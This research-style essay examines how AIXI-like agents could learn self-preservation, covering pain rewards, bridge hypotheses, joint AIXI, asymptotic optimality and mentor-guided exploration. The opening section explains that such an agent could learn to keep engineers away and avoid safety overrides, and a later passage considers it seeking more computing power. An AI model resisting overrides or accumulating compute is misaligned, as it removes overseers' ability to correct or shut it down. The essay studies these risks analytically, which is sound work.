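Wyeth still favours a pain-like reward for this stage, because without one, engineers would have to keep the agent from damaging itself while it built up enough background knowledge. He expects practical systems to need a handful of other tricks too. A penalty can make the agent careful with its arm early on, and the experiments can later extend that caution to its processor. The engineers would have to run the experiments themselves, since an agent penalised whenever someone touches its processor won't start them on its own.

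The lesson also gives the agent a reason to keep the engineers away. Wyeth suggests that the friend in the other room might change the player's moves because he dislikes what the player is doing, which would also describe a safety override. An agent that has learned to expect lower rewards when someone interferes with its processor will also avoid safety overrides, unless the engineers arrange the rewards so that it loses nothing from them.

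### Approximations and upgrades

Wyeth says his argument is well supported only if someone has built a very good approximation of AIXI. A real machine would only approximate *a*\*, and its approximations would improve as it got more computing power. When it recalculated its past choices, it would find some that it would no longer make, even though nobody had tampered with its processor.

Suppose a machine doubles its computing power and finds that it would now change 50 of its last 1,000 actions. It may treat those 50 as corrupted, notice that such cases become rarer as its computer gets faster, and conclude that it should seek more computing power. The reader who imagined BRAIN had similarly predicted that AIXI would improve BRAIN's hardware to bring its outputs closer to the ideal. Wyeth thinks this could happen under some methods of approximation, but he hasn't been able to prove it, because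 the approximations may not converge smoothly as computing power grows.

A reader of Wyeth's post argued that an approximation of AIXI with a rough model of itself could foresee fairly easily what it would lose if part of its computer failed. The reader thought it couldn't work out what a version of itself ten times smarter would achieve, let alone what that version would achieve after upgrading itself several more times. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases, and he considers it an open question whether the variant would pursue more computing power.

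## Agents whose world model includes themselves

Wyeth's variant of AIXI learns to protect its processor but still models its choices as being made outside the world. A more thorough repair would give the agent a hypothesis class that includes descriptions of the machine that computes it. If the false self-model is the only thing wrong with AIXI, this agent should avoid anvils without needing a trainer, a damage sensor or a magnet.

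In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob expects an agent with sound beliefs about itself to acquire a fear of death without anyone programming it in. He bases this on Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap in arguments of this kind. An agent may have several goals with different weights, and survival may help with one while hindering another. Suppose a robot values mapping a cave at 10 and saving a trapped climber at 100, and can reach the climber only by a route that will wreck it. The robot must survive to finish the map, but it does better by its own values if it saves the climber. So we can't tell whether an agent will protect itself without knowing all its goals and their weights.

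The objection has less force for AIXI, whose only goal is to maximize its total reward. If all its rewards are positive and it knows that an anvil would end them, it has a reason to avoid the anvil. But a robot in lasting pain would have a reason to seek the anvil, because an accurate self-model would let it predict that its destruction would end the pain.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger's proposal concerns the link between an agent's experiences and the world it thinks it is in. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* introduces the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M) in groups of four: CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY.

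Cai believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Each tile is white, grey or black and changes according to the tiles beside it. Cai takes each group of colours as a view of its neighbours to the south, west, north and east. In the third group, the northern tile looks cyan for the first time, and Cai has two ways to explain this:

| Hypothesis | How the tiles look to Cai | How the tiles change |
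|---|---|---|
| A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | Grey and white neighbours swap shades, but some white tiles turn black and some black tiles turn white |
| B | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | Grey and white neighbours swap shades |

Under hypothesis A, the northern tile really has turned black, so the grid needs complicated laws. Under hypothesis B, the laws are simple but Cai's view to the north is misleading. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours later.

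The middle column contains bridge hypotheses, which are beliefs about how experiences correspond to things in the world. The agent revises them like any other belief, and it has to take their complexity into account when it gives them probabilities. If Cai ignored this complexity, it could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some elaborate experience. If it accepted only the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world is shaped just like its own sensations.

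A bridge can also connect an agent's experiences to its own hardware. People had to discover that they think with their brains, and Aristotle believed that the brain cooled the blood. A robot that put its own transistors under a microscope might find that each has a positive or a negative voltage. It would then only have to work out which voltage it experiences as a 1. AIXI could inspect the same transistors but could never take this last step, because its formula identifies its experiences with the output of an environment program. Bensinger calls this identification a bridge axiom because no evidence can change it.

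Replacing the axiom with a hypothesis would change the argument about program length. An AIXI program needs extra code to stop sending percepts when the processor breaks. Suppose instead that the agent's hypothesis combines a physical world with the bridge "my experiences are the voltages in that processor." After the anvil lands, that world contains no such voltages, so the hypothesis predicts that the experiences end, with no separate clause about death. The agent would need extra bits to believe that it survived.

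Xia replies that any naturalistic reasoner a computer could run is already one of AIXI's programs, and that AIXI will come to rely on it if it predicts better than the others. Rob repeats the argument about program length that he used against programs that halt. He adds that AIXI may well contain a copy of him too, but that this doesn't help if AIXI ignores it.

Rob Bensinger admits that his proposal is informal and might have a worse flaw that nobody can see yet. One reader asked where the "self" comes into a bridge hypothesis. AIXI can learn that a magnifying glass turns its camera's picture upside down, which is also a belief about how the world reaches its senses. The reader couldn't see what distinguishes a filter inside the agent from one outside it. Bensinger's bridge from voltages to experiences suggests an answer, but he gives no algorithm for it, so nobody can yet prove a theorem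 about self-preservation.

### Predicting its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to include AIXI's actions in its model of the world. Ordinary AIXI uses programs that take actions as input and output percepts, while their joint AIXI uses programs that take no input and output the whole history of actions and percepts. Theorists had usually assumed this design would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter could find no detailed analysis of it.

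Joint AIXI gives an answer to Dai's rejoinder to Freeman. Dai pointed out that a program that works out the agent's outputs from physics predicts the same percepts for every plan, so it can't affect AIXI's choice. Joint AIXI evaluates an action by supposing that it has taken the action and asking what this would be evidence for. Write *h* for the history, *ν*ᵢ for each hypothesis, *w*ᵢ for its starting weight and *ξ* for their weighted sum. The probability of a percept *e* after an action *a* is then

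$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}\,\nu_i(e \mid ha)$$

The fraction is the current weight of a hypothesis, and it depends on how probable that hypothesis made the action *a* itself.

Suppose an agent can only wait or pull a lever, and it starts with two equally weighted hypotheses about what it will do. The first gives waiting a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.3. Joint AIXI gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.75 when it considers waiting and 0.125 when it considers pulling the lever. Ordinary AIXI would use 0.5 in both cases. Choosing actions by what they would be evidence for is called evidential decision theory. Its main rival is causal decision theory, which ordinary AIXI resembles.

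Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict actions, so unlike ordinary AIXI, it could also count an odd action in its memory as evidence of action corruption.

### A world that copies the last action

Wyeth and Hutter consider an extremely simple environment to find out whether joint AIXI can learn. The agent outputs 0 or 1, observes nothing, and receives the number it chose as its reward. A person would soon choose 1 every time. The history is a string of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it, such as 00 11 11 00.

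Ordinary AIXI handles this environment well. One of its programs copies its input and never makes a mistake. If that program is 10 bits long, it starts with a weight of about 1 in 1,000, so AIXI gives the true sequence of rewards at least that much probability, whatever the actions were.

Joint AIXI's programs have to predict the actions as well as the copying. Suppose an adversary picks the actions to make prediction as hard as possible. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved earlier that the universal distribution, which is the mixture joint AIXI uses, fails on some sequence of this kind. Every second bit is a copy, yet the mixture's probability for the copied bit keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount.

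These shortfalls compound, so if joint AIXI gives the copied bit a probability of 0.9 on 100 occasions, it gives the whole run a probability of at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The probability tends to zero as the shortfalls continue. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that joint AIXI can fail to learn an environment that ordinary AIXI is certain to learn.

Wyeth and Hutter then show that Solomonoff's normalisation, which scales up the probabilities until they add up to 1, solves part of the problem. It lets joint AIXI learn to predict any deterministic environment whose percepts never run out, even if an adversary picks the actions. The result does not cover environments that involve chance, such as a tray that gives a reward three times in four. They doubt that it extends to these environments, but the question is open.

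The two results together imply something about death that Wyeth and Hutter don't mention. After normalisation, the wrong bit's probability becomes negligible compared with the right bit's, so the probability missing before normalisation must have been semimeasure loss. If that loss is the chance of death, as Martin and colleagues proposed, joint AIXI would repeatedly assign a significant probability to dying in a world that contains only a copying machine. Normalisation removes this unfounded estimate, but it would also remove a justified estimate of the risk from an anvil.

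The positive theorem wouldn't cover an anvil in any case. It assumes that the agent never stops receiving percepts, and it applies only to percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes. It therefore guarantees nothing about what an agent believes about anvils if the agent has never dropped one.

No one knows how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary because the agent's choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class, so they can't rely on any of those hypotheses to predict those choices. But the sequence that defeats the agent is uncomputable, and joint AIXI may never produce it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments, and they prove nothing about whether it would preserve itself.

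### Planning for after the anvil

Joint AIXI's definition also leads to a difficulty with its planning that Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss. The agent predicts its own actions, but it still plans as AIXI does, by picking the best action at every future step.

Suppose joint AIXI is 99% sure that an anvil would break its processor. A broken processor would make the arm grasp a tool only once in 1,000 steps, by a fluke, while a sound one would do so half the time. Looking ahead to the step after the anvil, the agent finds that grasping the tool is its best action. It then supposes that it has grasped the tool and works out the probability that its processor is sound:

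$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83$$

The agent was at first 99% sure that the anvil would break its processor. Assuming that it will act correctly afterwards has made it 83% sure that the processor will survive. An agent that averaged over the actions it expects to take would give itself only a 0.6% chance of grasping the tool.

Self-AIXI plans in something like this second way. It is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy. It searches only for the best next action, and it predicts its later behaviour instead of assuming that behaviour will be ideal. If it expects to be useless after an anvil hits it, it counts that loss when choosing an action.

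Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so the starting weight of each policy-environment pair is the product of their separate weights. In this model, a policy can respond only to the agent's history. Self-AIXI could learn that it tends to do nothing after seeing an anvil land, but it would represent this as a habit rather than damage. An anvil that fell out of sight couldn't, in this model, change its policy at all.

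### Other embedded designs

Reflective AIXI addresses the problem that AIXI is too hard to compute to belong to its own hypothesis class. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added hypotheses that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer can approximate such an oracle through a series of guesses that eventually settles. They see its main limitation as the assumption of unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

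In the most extreme version of Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence, the agent is a group of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Destroying the agent is easy to represent because the world can overwrite those bits. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. In their review, they mention no theorem about self-preservation for this design, reflective AIXI or Self-AIXI.

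*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) presents the most developed design. Its agents' hypotheses are whole universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings. The paper uses a relative of the reflective oracle to build a hypothesis class that includes every computable universe and also universes containing agents like these. If the agent gives the true universe some weight at the start, its predictions converge to the truth.

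These agents can learn about themselves from other agents. Suppose a program for the agent takes 1,000 bits and a program for its surroundings, which include a near-copy of the agent, takes 1,500. A single program for both might take only 1,550, because it can reuse code. Shorter programs get more weight, so the agent starts out favouring universes in which other agents resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of simplicity prior always links an agent's beliefs about itself with its beliefs about its surroundings.

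Their main application is cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that meets an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

The same reasoning might let an agent learn from seeing a crushed twin. However, Meulemans and colleagues say that their requirements for a theory of embedded agents don't cover cases where the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. A falling anvil is an extreme case of the environment doing so. Their guarantee of true predictions also applies only to the history the agent lives through. An agent that drops the anvil on itself may have no later chance to correct its beliefs.

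### Mistakes that can't be undone

LessWrong commenter V_V thought Bensinger had misdiagnosed the problem. In V_V's view, anvils are dangerous to any agent that learns by trial and error in a world where some mistakes are permanent, whether or not the agent can represent itself.

In an ergodic world, the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes such a world. V_V argued that a learner in a non-ergodic world needs prior knowledge. People know without trying it that cutting off a finger would be bad for them, and an autonomous robot would need equivalent knowledge. V_V expected self-representation to be the easier problem once designers had found a way to supply this knowledge.

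A later theorem gives this view considerable support. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, the gap between its expected future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero. This is a modest demand because an agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by acting as well as possible from inside the pit.

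The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, every event will either happen or become inaccessible, so the agent will end up either destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it never again gets a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. A robot that can't possibly hurt itself can't do much else either, and they compare its situation with mental hospitals, where staff know that patients can harm themselves even with a pen.

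The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything again and again. Suppose it gives up dropping anvils on its processor after three attempts that did no harm. Some other computable environment matches the true one exactly until the fourth anvil drops, then gives maximal reward forever. An agent that never dropped the fourth anvil there would fall short of the best possible reward forever, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. Since the agent can't tell the two environments apart beforehand, it must drop the fourth anvil at some point, and the same argument applies to the fifth.

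If each attempt has at least a probability *ε* of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If *ε* is 1%, this is about 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average. Their results cover all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even in worlds that contain a heaven.

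As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. He later recognised this as when he gave up on asymptotic optimality.

The theorem holds whatever the agent believes about itself, so even a perfect self-model wouldn't save an agent committed to trying everything. But the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that can take a safe reward of 0.5 at every step or try an action that may start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. At first, one try raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action has failed at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent settles for the safe reward.

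AIXI might leave an anvil alone for the same reason, because experimenting would mean giving up reward. It still wouldn't count the loss of its processor. V_V's diagnosis therefore explains how an agent with a true self-model could destroy itself out of ignorance, but not why AIXI would undervalue its processor even after a careful education in physics, which is the fault Bensinger described.

### Exploring through a mentor

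If exploring might kill an agent, it can let someone else explore instead. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, who might be a person. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn a lot by watching. On other steps, it takes the action that it expects to earn the most reward.

Mentee has a finite amount to learn, so it asks for help less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They assume that Mentee's list of possible mentor policies includes the true one and that Mentee doesn't look too far ahead.

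They tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps.

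A mentor can protect the agent from dangers the mentor doesn't recognise, whereas the trainer with the punishment button must recognise a danger to punish the agent for approaching it. A mentor might never take some fatal series of actions simply because it is long and unfamiliar, and Mentee will then not take it while exploring, even if neither knows it is fatal.

Mentee's own decisions are less well protected. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could generalise badly and destroy itself on a step when it isn't exploring. On those steps it chooses much as AIXI does, so it also fails to model its own processor. If the mentor never drops an anvil, Mentee gets no evidence about what anvils do to processors, and it may later decide to pull the lever.

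An earlier design by Vanessa Kosoy is stricter. Her agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take the same action there, so it would never pull a lever that the mentor had left alone. But the design requires a world with a limited number of states that the agent can fully observe. In a more complicated world, the agent may never be in exactly the same state twice.

### Learning from the deaths of others

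Bensinger replied to V_V that people learn about death by watching others. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob applies the same reasoning to a hallucinogen he has never taken. He could study its effects on mice, other people or simulated brains, then use his beliefs about how his experiences depend on his brain to predict how it would affect him. He can do this because he thinks of himself as "one mind among many", and AIXI can't think of itself that way.

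An agent could gain a lot by learning from what happens to machines like itself. Suppose a robot has watched anvils fall on ten machines of its own design, and all ten stopped for good. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from past cases, gives the next machine an 11 in 12 chance of stopping too. If the robot knows that it is such a machine and expects 500 of future reward, its expected loss from dropping an anvil on itself is about 458. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is like the others in this respect, the expected loss falls to about 46. The robot took no risk to learn this, but the value of what it learned depends on its bridge hypothesis.

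V_V answered that people are born with some concept of being dead and an assumption that it is worth little, rather than learning that death is bad by watching others. On this view, they use experience to find out what causes death. This may be true of people, but a reward maximiser with positive rewards might not need the assumption, as long as it understood that its rewards would stop when it died.

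Even after seeing a thousand other machines crushed, an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually drop an anvil on itself. It would still have to allow for a computable world in which the next anvil brings maximal reward forever, and it would test that possibility. Bensinger's robot stays safe only if it can dismiss that world as too improbable to be worth testing. It must therefore have an accurate self-model and also be willing to leave some questions unanswered.

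An agent whose world model includes itself also needs examples of how hardware like its own fails. The first robot with a new kind of processor can't watch others of its kind fail, though it could learn something from similar machines. It also can't learn from other robots that one of its own bearings is overheating now, so it would still need a damage sensor. Similarly, people who know their bodies but feel no pain can miss an injury. But if the robot understood what the overheating would lead to and cared about the rewards it would lose, engineers could send the sensor reading as an observation, without reducing its reward.
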